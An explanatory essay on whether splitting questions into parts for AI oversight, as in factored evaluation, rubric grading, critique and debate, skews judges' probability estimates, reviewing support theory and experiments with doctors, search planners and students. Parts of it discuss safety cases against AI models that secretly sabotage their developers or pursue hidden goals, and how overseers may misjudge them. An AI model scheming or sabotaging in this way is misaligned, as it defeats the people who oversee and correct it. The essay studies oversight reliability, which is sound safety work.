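# Does decomposing questions for oversight distort probability judgments?

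## How oversight splits questions into parts, and why that could shift probabilities

Oversight of an AI system means judging its outputs so that its developers can correct it in training, decide whether to release it and catch harm once people use it. In the simplest method, a person reads an answer and rates it. When the answer is long or difficult, researchers often use decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones and combining their answers to answer the original question. Each smaller question is called a branch, and the person or model whose verdict the method relies on is called the judge.

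Psychologists have found that splitting an event into parts can change how probable people think it is. People often give a lower probability for "a fatal accident" than for "a fatal traffic accident, a drowning or any other fatal accident", although both descriptions cover the same event. If judges do this when they check an AI system, their verdict depends partly on how someone split the question. Splitting could raise or lower their estimate, and the change could make it more accurate rather than less.

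### Why supervisors split questions

The most obvious reason to split questions into parts is the length of the outputs being judged. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe that human overseers must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models. On their 3,957 test questions, some of which involve spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers, panels of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time.

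A part can be easy to check even when nobody could check the whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a code change too large for an expert to review carefully during training. A second system reviews it and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

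Short answers can also be hard to judge, because quality has many dimensions. Malaquias (2026), who tests language models on Brazilian Portuguese chats in *Prosa*, points out that giving one overall score requires the judge to combine these dimensions, while judging a single criterion is simpler.

Some parts remain hard to judge, though. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimating the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately altered model is to that agent. Experts may disagree, and there is no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition still helps as long as people judge each subtask more reliably than the main task, but they call it an open question how far this is true of AI safety research.

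One experiment suggests that the effect of splitting questions depends on the task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model split questions into subtasks and pass the subtasks it had low confidence in to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but did not rise on three sets of deception problems. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's subtasks for these problems covered the topic of the conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The experiment used only 191 questions in all, so the figure for each kind of task is based on few questions.

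### One safety report, four methods

Suppose we want to check a developer's conclusion, in a long safety report, that its new model cannot cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. Google DeepMind made this kind of case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its researchers argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to do such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

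In factored evaluation, different judges assess different parts of an argument, often without seeing the other parts. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of the argument and stated how likely it was to hold, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. For the safety report, one judge would decide whether the tests show that the model lacks stealth, and another would decide whether a model without stealth could not do severe harm.

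Rubric grading replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. In the definition from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a model marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the score is the weighted sum of the marks, with weights that add up to one. A rubric for the safety report might include whether it defines "severe harm" and whether the testers gave the model being tested the tools it will have in use. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that such a sum treats the criteria as independent, linear contributions. With ten equal weights, a report that fails only the one criterion that matters therefore still scores 0.9. A supervisor who approves every report above some cutoff uses the score much like a probability, although it isn't one.

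In critique, a person or model points out flaws in an answer, and the judge reads these before deciding. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries of texts. A critic of the safety report might object that the stealth tests were harder to pass than real sabotage would be to carry out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in turn before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The possible arguments and replies form a tree too large to show anyone, so the judge sees a single path through it. One debater would defend the report, the other would attack the stealth tests, and after a few exchanges the judge might only have to rule on how the developer scored one of those tests.

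### The rules of probability

Three rules are enough to follow what can go wrong. Suppose the report's conclusion is correct if three conditions hold: the developer's list of routes to harm is complete (R), the tests measured the model's abilities correctly (T), and the model runs under the conditions of the tests once in use (D). For steps that must all hold, the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on the steps before it:

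P(R and T and D) = P(R) × P(T given R) × P(D given R and T)

If each factor is 0.9, the result is 0.729. (A conclusion can be true even though the argument for it fails. If that is possible here, 0.729 is a minimum.)

When parts are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add. We can sort the ways the argument can fail by which condition fails first. The probability that R fails is 0.1, that R holds but T fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and that R and T hold but D fails is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. No two of these can happen together, so the probability that the argument fails is their sum, 0.271, which equals 1 − 0.729.

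A judge who sees only the question about the tests will usually give the probability of T, not the probability of T given R. Multiplying these unconditional answers gives the right result only if the conditions are independent. If three conditions each have a probability of 0.9 and we don't know how they are related, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Long arguments also require very high confidence in each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of an argument that an AI system would not be dangerously useful to hackers. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

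The direction of the error depends on the argument's structure. When every step must hold and the steps tend to be true or false together, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a result. Bowkis and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which ten research papers each give evidence that an agent is safe, but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. Someone who counts them as ten independent reasons will be far too confident, because if the theory is wrong, all ten fail.

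The remaining rule is that two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability. A packed description names the event as a whole, such as "The conclusion is wrong." An unpacked description lists the ways the same event could happen, such as "The conclusion is wrong because the list of routes is incomplete, because the tests mismeasured the model, because it runs under other conditions, or for any other reason." The last phrase is the catch-all category. Without it, the list may leave something out and so describe a narrower event, which cannot be more probable than the whole. Similarly, a direct judgment, the probability a judge gives to the whole question, can be compared with a rebuilt judgment, the probability calculated from answers about the parts. The two agree if the judge follows the rules and the parts cover everything.

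### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A judge is coherent if their probabilities are consistent with one another under these rules. A judge is calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen over many cases. For example, about 20% of the reports they give a 20% chance of error turn out to be wrong. Accuracy is how close the probabilities are to the truth in each case. It is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome (1 if the conclusion was wrong, 0 if it was right), so lower scores are better.

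In a hypothetical set of 100 safety reports, 20 have wrong conclusions. Three judges state the probability that each report's conclusion is wrong.

| Judge | Probability given to the 20 wrong reports | Probability given to the 80 right reports | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.183 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good report from a bad one. Ben is just as coherent but much too trusting. Cleo is badly calibrated, since every report she gave a 0.60 chance of being wrong was wrong, and none of those she gave a 0.10 chance were. If she also gave the 20 wrong reports a 0.50 chance of being right, she would be incoherent too, because 0.60 and 0.50 add up to more than one, but she would still be by far the most accurate of the three.

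Ada's situation occurs in practice. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether an AI agent had completed its task. On a set of programming problems, one method looked well calibrated because its average confidence was 0.69 and the agents succeeded 73% of the time, but it ranked successes above failures no better than chance.

Suppose a list of possible flaws raises each judge's probability of error by ten percentage points on every report. Ben's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and his score improves from 0.183 to 0.163. Ada's rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and her score worsens from 0.160 to 0.170. Both now contradict their earlier answers to the same question, so an experimenter who checked only for coherence would find the same fault in both and miss that the list improved Ben's score.

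### The argument for distortion

The worry about oversight can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Listing the parts of an event raises the probability that people give it.
2. Models that serve as judges behave in the same way.
3. Combining the answers about the parts does not cancel the error.
4. Oversight methods show judges unbalanced lists, which describe one side of the question in more detail than the other.

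If all four hold, judges will lean towards whichever side has the longer list. For example, a judge who reads a dozen ways in which the safety report could be wrong will overestimate the chance that it is wrong.

Each premise could be false while the others are true. Longer lists often raise people's probability estimates, but not always, and in some experiments they lowered them. Models might not share this habit, or might share only some of it. The two models tested in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gave "X or Y" less probability than the sum of their separate answers for X and Y, by 0.137 for one model and 0.041 for the other. Extra detail can also make a model less accepting. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models that checked compliance work did not miss more errors when they saw an elaborate record of how someone had done it, and some rejected correct work more often. This is only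 indirect evidence, because a record of procedure is not a list of an event's parts.

Whether the error survives depends partly on how the answers are combined. If three steps should each get a probability of 0.85 but judges give each 0.90, the product rises from 0.614 to 0.729, so a five-point error grows to more than eleven points. If the branches are instead mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, a supervisor can divide each answer by the sum of all the answers, which removes the error completely if the judge inflated them all in the same proportion.

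Some oversight methods produce unbalanced lists by design, but others need not. A critic who looks only for flaws writes a one-sided list. Two debaters of equal skill may unpack both sides about equally, and a rubric writer can choose how many criteria to include for each kind of fault.

### What a list can bring to mind

A longer list may raise a probability by reminding the judge of something they had forgotten, and in that case the higher figure is the better one. Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where a person should go on holiday, before a judge who knows about passports but has not thought of them. Bali seems clearly better than Alaska until one debater mentions that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The other then points out that an expedited service takes two weeks.

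Saunders and colleagues found that people looking for flaws in summaries caught about 50% more of them when they had a model's critiques. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar exercise done without a model, in which outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for routes to severe harm that require no stealth. One of their examples was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nothing in the case's stated branches would have prompted a reader to think of that example.

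Help with subtasks can also narrow what people notice. When Shi and colleagues gave raters a model's breakdown of each problem, with many of the answers filled in, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The raters were mostly reviewing the model's answers, so deference probably explains more of the drop than the splitting does.

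King and colleagues make the clearest recent case for decomposition. They had a model break the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into subclaims, rate each one separately against the record of what the agent did, and multiply the ratings. With Qwen-3.8 27B, the average gap between confidence and actual success was 0.18 to 0.49 for direct judgments, depending on the set of tasks, and 0.09 to 0.13 with this method. In a further test, the gap was 0.38 when they only told the model to reason by breaking the claim down, 0.35 when they showed it the full breakdown but asked for one overall number, and 0.10 when it rated the parts separately and multiplied the ratings. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from separate rating and multiplication. Multiplying numbers below one can only lower the result, and the direct judgments had been much too high, so the same procedure could make an overly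 cautious judge less accurate.

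## Support theory: why a more detailed description seems more likely

The premise that people judge an event more likely when its parts are listed comes mainly from support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Their theory attaches judged probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves as standard probability theory does. It therefore allows the same person to give different probabilities to a packed description, which names the event as a whole, and an unpacked one, which lists its parts.

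### The formula

A description's support is the strength of the evidence it brings to the judge's mind. That evidence can be a hard figure, such as a homicide rate, or only an impression, such as how closely a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, is true, the judged probability of A is its share of their combined support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

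Take a judge who has read the developer's safety report. Suppose that for this judge "the conclusion is wrong" has a support of 20 and "the conclusion is right" has a support of 60. (The units mean nothing; only the ratio matters.) The judge puts the probability that the conclusion is wrong at 20/80, or 0.25, and the probability that it is right at 60/80, or 0.75. The two answers add up to one, and they would with any other numbers, because both fractions have the same denominator:

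P(A, B) + P(B, A) = (s(A) + s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

Support theory predicts that the probabilities a judge gives to a possibility and its alternative add up to one, a property called binary complementarity. This makes the theory easier to test, because a judge who favoured whichever possibility the question mentioned would give two answers that add up to more than one.

### Showing a list and asking separate questions

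The formula alone doesn't explain why a list would raise a probability. For that, the theory needs an assumption about how support changes when someone spells out the branches. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky gave the assumption its current form in 1997, and Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate it with a man called Joe who may fly to Miami this year, either for business or for pleasure:

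s(Miami) ≤ s(Miami for business or Miami for pleasure) ≤ s(Miami for business) + s(Miami for pleasure)

The first inequality, implicit subadditivity, means that a packed description has no more support than a single description that lists its branches. The second, explicit subadditivity, means that this list, judged as a whole, has no more support than the branches have in total when people judge each one separately.

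To see how much the difference can matter, suppose the safety report can be wrong in the three ways described earlier (an incomplete list of routes to harm, faulty tests or different conditions in use), and that these do not overlap. "Wrong" has a support of 20, as before. A description that lists all three ways has 30. Each way on its own has 15, which makes 45 in total. When the judge considers one of them alone, the alternative is everything else: the report is right, or it is wrong in one of the other two ways. Let this alternative have a support of 75. (That is less than 60 + 15 + 15 = 90 because the alternative is itself a packed description.)

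| What the judge answers | Calculation | Probability that the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One question, no list | 20 / (20 + 60) | 0.25 |
| One question with the three ways listed | 30 / (30 + 60) | 0.33 |
| Three separate questions, answers added | 3 × 15 / (15 + 75) | 0.50 |

Critique resembles the second row because it produces one verdict after a list of flaws. Factored evaluation is closer to the third because it produces a separate answer for each branch. The match isn't exact, since the inequalities apply to mutually exclusive branches, whereas factored evaluation often multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all hold.

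Listing ways the report could be right has the opposite effect. If the judge also reads such a list, and support for the report being right rises from 60 to 90, the probability that it is wrong falls back to 30/120, or 0.25.

Many experiments compare the first row with the third, which measures both inequalities at once. So we can't tell from a large gap how much a list alone would raise the judged probability.

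### Causes of death and car faults

In the standard example of support theory, described in *Generating Support* (Eva and Brooks, 1999), people estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person will die of natural causes. They typically give a higher figure if the question mentions heart disease, pneumonia or lung cancer than if it mentions no examples. The theory also predicts that naming car accidents, fires and drowning as unnatural causes should lower the estimate.

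Sixteen years before Tversky and Koehler's paper, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied a similar problem with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery, the ignition system and vandalism, and a catch-all branch for other problems. One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree without three of the named branches.

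When three branches are removed from a diagram of a car's possible faults, the faults they covered can still occur, so their probability should move to the catch-all branch. If those branches would have received 40 of the 100 cases, the catch-all branch should grow by 40. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) starts from the finding that it grows by less. The rest of the probability goes to the branches that people can still see.

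### Four experiments with doctors and medical students

The most detailed evidence on people with relevant training comes from medicine. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports four experiments, each with a short description of a patient.

The first involved 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. The patient was a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period had begun four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same three options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Redelmeier and colleagues told both groups that the patient had only one condition, so each doctor's probabilities should add up to 100%.

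"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the last four lines of the long list. Doctors gave it 50% on average, but gave the four lines a combined 69%. Because the total was fixed, the combined share of the two diagnoses on both lists had to fall. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while ectopic pregnancy, by subtraction, fell only from about 19% to about 15%. If the longer list had only added support to the catch-all category, the two diagnoses should have shrunk in the same proportion. Perhaps doctors see appendicitis as a more direct alternative to gastroenteritis in explaining the pain, or perhaps the difference is noise, since each group had only about 30 doctors.

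The second experiment asked separate questions. Its 52 participants were expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and its patient was a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, which between them cover every possibility:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
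| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

With a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%, the total is well above 100%.

In the third experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 final-year medical students in Toronto about the same patient, but with only two possible outcomes. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, averaging 78%, and the other half judged the probability that he would die there, averaging 21%. The total was 99% (confidence interval 94% to 104%), consistent with the 100% that binary complementarity requires.

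In the fourth experiment, another 148 students in Toronto made a decision instead of estimating a probability. They read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus who had a fever and a headache. For half of them, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, the same sentence also named an infection inside the skull, bleeding around the brain and two kinds of inflammation affecting the brain. The students then decided whether to recommend a head scan, which is not a normal test for sinusitis. Of those who read the short sentence, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. This is the closest of the four experiments to critique, because the students read a list and then made a single decision.

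### Search planners

Like physicians, options traders gave totals that were too high in a study cited by Koehler and colleagues. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) also mentions a study in which 65% of physicians judging causes of chest pain gave the individual causes probabilities that added up to too much. Hill's own experiment is more useful because it separated the effect of thinking about the branches from the sum of their probabilities.

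When someone is lost in the wilderness, planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also estimate a probability for the "rest of the world", which means everywhere outside the search area. This standard procedure is unbalanced because it divides the search area into parts but treats the rest of the world as a single category.

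Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. On average, they had planned about 26 real searches. Each man first estimated the probability that a missing deer hunter in a fictional case was inside the search area and the probability that he was outside it. Half of the men then gave a probability for each of five segments inside the area, while the others did so for each of five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone answered the first two questions again.

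Considering the branches changed the planners' overall answers only slightly. The average probability that the hunter had left rose from 0.19 to 0.22 among planners who considered the five exits and fell from 0.16 to 0.14 among those who considered the five segments. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the side they had considered. Eight of those 11 were in the more experienced half, so there is no sign that experience protects against the effect.

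The sums moved much further. The planners' probabilities for the five segments added up to 1.07 on average, although they had initially given the whole area 0.82. For the five exits, the sum was 0.72, compared with an initial 0.19. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the branches more in total than they had given the whole. A supervisor who estimated the probability by adding the answers would have concluded that the hunter had probably left, while the planners still thought he probably hadn't.

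Even a modest error in the starting probability can delay a rescue. Suppose a search of the whole area would have a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he were there. If the search fails, a planner who began with a 0.10 probability that he was outside should raise it to 0.18, while one who began with 0.25 should raise it to 0.40. Hill writes that the most common reason for a late rescue is that the person had left the search area and the planners took too long to extend it. Unpacking the search area may contribute to this delay, but the experiment cannot show that it does, because the case was fictional and had no right answer. Hill also warns against the opposite error, because searchers often walk past a victim who is inside the area.

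### Memory and attention

Tversky, Koehler and their co-authors give two reasons why a longer description would have more support. Listing possibilities can remind people of some they had forgotten, or draw their attention to some they already had in mind.

Both memory and attention could play a part in the actress's case. A tired doctor might not think of a kidney infection until it is listed, and a doctor who has thought of it may still take it more seriously when it is listed separately. Memory is a poor explanation for the heart attack case, because everyone knows that a patient who doesn't die this year might die later. Each question only asked about one part of a timeline, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute that result to attention.

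Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, propose a more specific account of what attention does. They argue that people judging one possibility compare it with a single composite of the alternatives, instead of considering each alternative separately. Suppose a shop was burgled by someone with a key, and there are four suspects, all employees. The key points to each suspect equally, so with no other evidence each should get a probability of 0.25. But a judge who asks "Was it this employee or some other employee?" may notice only that the key fits both descriptions, and answer 0.5. If four judges each do this for a different suspect, their answers add up to 2 instead of 1.

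A composite also loses the details of the possibilities it combines. If one of the other suspects is left-handed, the judge still doesn't think of "someone else" as left-handed, so evidence that the burglar was left-handed may add little support for "someone else". The same evidence gets full weight when the question names that suspect.

A reminder can make a judgment more accurate, but extra attention to a possibility that the judge had already weighed properly does not. Eva and Brooks report an experiment with medical and automotive students which suggests that reminding is not the whole explanation. Listing more alternatives lowered the students' probability for the main diagnosis even when experts considered the added alternatives implausible, although plausible alternatives lowered it further. (Eva and Brooks have their own explanation, which is that a list makes the whole category seem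 larger.)

### More evidence can make the excess larger

Koehler and colleagues found that the excess often grows as people learn more about a case. They call this the enhancement effect.

In their first experiment, 115 people at Stanford judged a college student's likely major. They knew one course the student had taken and that the major was one of four social sciences: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The instructions explained that giving one major a 35% chance meant giving the other three a combined 65%. Each participant judged all four majors for every course, but the questions came in mixed order and used different students' names, so that nothing prompted people to make their answers add up to 100%.

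All but seven participants gave totals above one. The average depended on the course:

| Course taken | Total probability of the four majors |
|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.18 |
| Western Civilization | 1.96 |
| French Literature | 1.61 |
| Modern Physics | 1.42 |

A second group rated how closely each course was related to each major, from 0 to 10. Statistics averaged about 7 and physics about 2. Having taken statistics makes a student look like a typical economist, but also like a typical psychologist and a typical sociologist, so when people judge one major at a time, each seems more likely. The actual probabilities can't all rise, because the student has exactly one of the four majors, and if one becomes more likely, at least one other must become less likely.

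The formula needs an addition to produce this result. Let w be the fraction of the alternatives' support that remains when they are packed together. The probability of one major is then

P(A, not A) = s(A) / (s(A) + w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)))

If w is always 0.5 and the four majors have equal support, each gets a probability of 0.4, for a total of 1.6. Doubling every support value changes nothing, because the factor of two cancels. Koehler and colleagues therefore let w fall as the evidence for the major in question becomes stronger:

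w = 1 − b × s(A)

The reasoning is that a judge who already has a strong candidate puts less effort into thinking through the others. In the first experiment, the best-fitting value of b was 0.107. If all four majors have a support of 2, w is 0.79 and the total is about 1.19. If all four have a support of 7, w is 0.25 and the total is about 2.28. The actual totals for physics and statistics were 1.42 and 2.18, so this simplified version gets the direction right but exaggerates the difference. Predictions based on the separate ratings for each pair of course and major correlated 0.94 with people's average answers, compared with 0.62 when w was constant.

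The effect also appeared when Koehler and colleagues added evidence about a single case. Participants read two crime stories, each with four suspects and one culprit, and judged two of the suspects in each. They then read further details that made nearly all the suspects look worse. The four suspects' probabilities rose from a total of 1.67 to 1.94 in the embezzlement story, and from 1.43 to 1.81 in the murder story. The only suspect whose probability fell was an artist for whom the new details provided an alibi. Across their experiments, adding evidence of this kind raised the totals by about 20% on average.

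A reviewer of a failed AI system could be in the same position. If the logs contain some sign of each of four possible causes, and four people investigate one cause each, each may report that their cause is probably the right one. A longer log with more signs of every cause would make this worse.

### Does the question itself act as a hint?

A question can carry information. If a researcher asks a doctor whether a patient has an ectopic pregnancy, the doctor may reasonably assume there is a reason for asking. People would then raise their estimates because they took the question as a hint, and support theory would not be needed to explain the increase.

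Redelmeier and colleagues reply first that the students' answers showed binary complementarity. The probability of survival given by one group and the probability of death given by another added up to 99%. If being asked about an outcome made it seem likelier, both groups should have answered too high, and the total should have been well above 100%. Brenner and Koehler make the same point about questions that set one specific possibility against another, where the two answers also typically add up to 100%.

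This reply refutes the idea that people add a fixed amount to whatever the question mentions. It is weaker against the subtler objection that people take the mention of a possibility as a hint. A question about survival also brings death to mind, so a doctor learns nothing from which of the two the researcher chose to mention, but a question about one diagnosis out of dozens might well seem like a hint. Binary complementarity also has exceptions. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the judged probabilities of two opposite possibilities added up to more than one in some cases and less than one in others.

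Two other replies work better against the subtler version. In the heart attack experiment, the physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to see a hint in their own. And in one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the question was chosen by chance. People took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit is unrelated to family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

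These replies concern separate questions about each branch, so they do less to rule out the possibility that people take a hint from what someone chose to put on a list. The students who read about the journalist may have thought an infection inside the skull was worth a scan because a medical researcher had chosen to mention it. Russo and Kolzow considered a related possibility for fault trees and varied how credible the tree's source seemed, since people who trust a diagram may assume it leaves out nothing important. In critique, such a hint may be worth taking, since a competent critic mentions a flaw because there is evidence for it.

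### How large the effects are

Brenner and Koehler list nine papers, published between 1974 and 1999, in which separate probabilities for a complete set of possibilities added up to more than one. Tversky co-authored five of them. Some of the others, including two by Karl Halvor Teigen from 1974 and one by Peterson and Pitz from 1988, came before support theory and so were not attempts to confirm it. Most of the nine test the same idea with new questions rather than repeat the original experiment. Together they cover experts and laypeople, and estimates of frequency as well as probability.

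The size of the excess varies a lot. Peterson and Pitz asked how many games a baseball team would win in a season and divided the answers into three ranges. Koehler trained people to recognise three strains of an invented flu from patients' symptoms, and found larger totals when the symptoms pointed to more than one strain.

| Question | Number of possibilities | Total (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
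| Survival or death in hospital (Redelmeier and colleagues) | 2 | 0.99 |
| Flu strain (Koehler) | 3 | 1.07 to 1.28 |
| Baseball wins (Peterson and Pitz) | 3 | 1.26 to 1.86 |
| Outcome after a heart attack (Redelmeier and colleagues) | 4 | 1.64 |
| Culprit in a crime story (Koehler and colleagues) | 4 | 1.43 to 1.94 |
| Major, judged from one course (Koehler and colleagues) | 4 | 1.42 to 2.18 |

Asking about frequency rather than probability reduces the excess. When Koehler and colleagues asked what proportion of the social science students in a French Literature course had each major, the total was 1.11, compared with 1.57 when they asked for the probability that one particular student had it. For the statistics course the reduction was smaller, from 1.87 to 1.61.

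All of these totals come from separate questions. The effect of a list alone seems to be smaller, at least in the two experiments that allow a comparison. In Hill's experiment, considering the branches moved the planners' overall answers by two to four percentage points, while the sums moved by 25 points or more. In a further experiment, Koehler and colleagues asked 151 people for the probability that a student majored in, say, economics "rather than another social science", and asked another 31 the same question with the other three majors named. Averaged over six student descriptions, the totals were 1.63 without the names and 1.43 with them. Naming the alternatives therefore lowered the average probability of a major by about five points, from 0.41 to 0.36, and removed about a third of the excess over 1. The remaining two thirds came from asking about the majors one at a time.

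Both experiments probably understate how much a list can raise a probability judgment when people have forgotten some of the possibilities. The participants already knew which four majors were possible, and the planners had a map in front of them. The doctors judging the actress's case had no such help, and unpacking the catch-all category raised its judged probability by 19 points. However, they also estimated a separate probability for each added diagnosis, which may explain part of the rise.

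### Which answer is closer to the truth

The experiment with the actress doesn't show which group of doctors was closer to the truth, because Redelmeier and colleagues gave no correct diagnosis. The short list's 50% for the catch-all category could be too low, or the long list's 69% could be too high.

We can tell that a set of separate answers is too high overall without finding out which possibility is true. If exactly one of four possibilities is true, their correct probabilities must average 0.25, so people's answers are too high when they average 0.41. In the heart attack experiment, outside data confirm the overestimate, because each of the four groups of physicians gave its outcome a higher probability than the outcome's frequency in published studies.

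In that situation, listing the alternatives is a remedy. It brought the totals in the experiment on majors closer to one. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise doctors considering a single diagnosis to spell out what else the patient might have and to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

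## Cases where listing parts has no effect or the opposite effect

According to support theory, listing an event's parts can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that even the increase is unreliable. In 1997 Rottenstreich and Tversky expected a list to raise the judged probability in three problems, and it did so in two. In one of those two, people gave a higher probability to a criminal trial ending in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to it not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because many had forgotten that juries can fail to agree. A list that contains nothing people have forgotten may raise the judgment much less, and some lists lower it.

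### Typical and atypical examples

In an earlier study, Hadjichristidis and other colleagues found that students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". In the standard example of support theory, naming heart disease and lung cancer raised the probability instead. Asthma and flu kill far fewer people than heart disease does, so the direction of the effect may depend on which examples the question names.

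The 2001 experiment tested this with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. Some students instead read "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others read "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions describe the same event, because "some other types of pets" covers every pet not named. But a tarantula, unlike a horse, is a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

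Two more groups spent a minute studying a list of words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses", supposedly for a memory test, and then answered the question without an example. If examples affected answers only by reminding people of them, seeing the word in the list should have worked as well as seeing it in the question.

| What the students saw | Average judgment over seven items |
|---|---|
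| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Atypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| Typical example in the word list only | 55.1% |
| Atypical example in the word list only | 55.0% |

The typical example made almost no difference, while the atypical one lowered the judgment by nearly 12 points. The atypical example had this effect only when it was part of the question, so having horses in mind was not enough to lower the judgment.

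Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples left judgments unchanged, while listing atypical ones lowered them. In one comparison, people judged whether a businessman does business with "a European country" or with "England, France, or some other European country". Rottenstreich had helped develop support theory into its current form, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work of the theory's opponents.

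In the question about Sarah, the atypical example was also unlikely, so the experiment can't show which property mattered. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that Sloman and colleagues separated the two. Atypical examples lowered a judgment if they were less likely than the examples people would have thought of themselves, and raised it if they were more likely. For example, the list "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" lowered the judged probability of dying from a disease.

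### How a weak example displaces stronger ones

Sloman and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people read a category narrowly. Someone considering whether Sarah hates some pets thinks of a few typical cases, such as spiders and snakes, rather than every kind of pet, and judges how well those cases fit. Naming tarantulas changes nothing because the person was already thinking of something similar. Naming horses directs their attention to a case that fits Sarah badly, and they may consider it instead of the spiders.

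Alternatively, people may consider both the listed example and the cases they think of unprompted, but average their support instead of adding it. Suppose spiders and snakes, which come to mind unprompted, give "Sarah hates some pets" a support of 60, horses, the listed example, give it 20, and "Sarah loves all pets" has a support of 60. Without the example, the judged probability that Sarah hates some pets is 60/120, or 0.50. If people add the support from horses, it rises to 80/140, or 0.57. If they average 60 and 20, it falls to 40/100, or 0.40.

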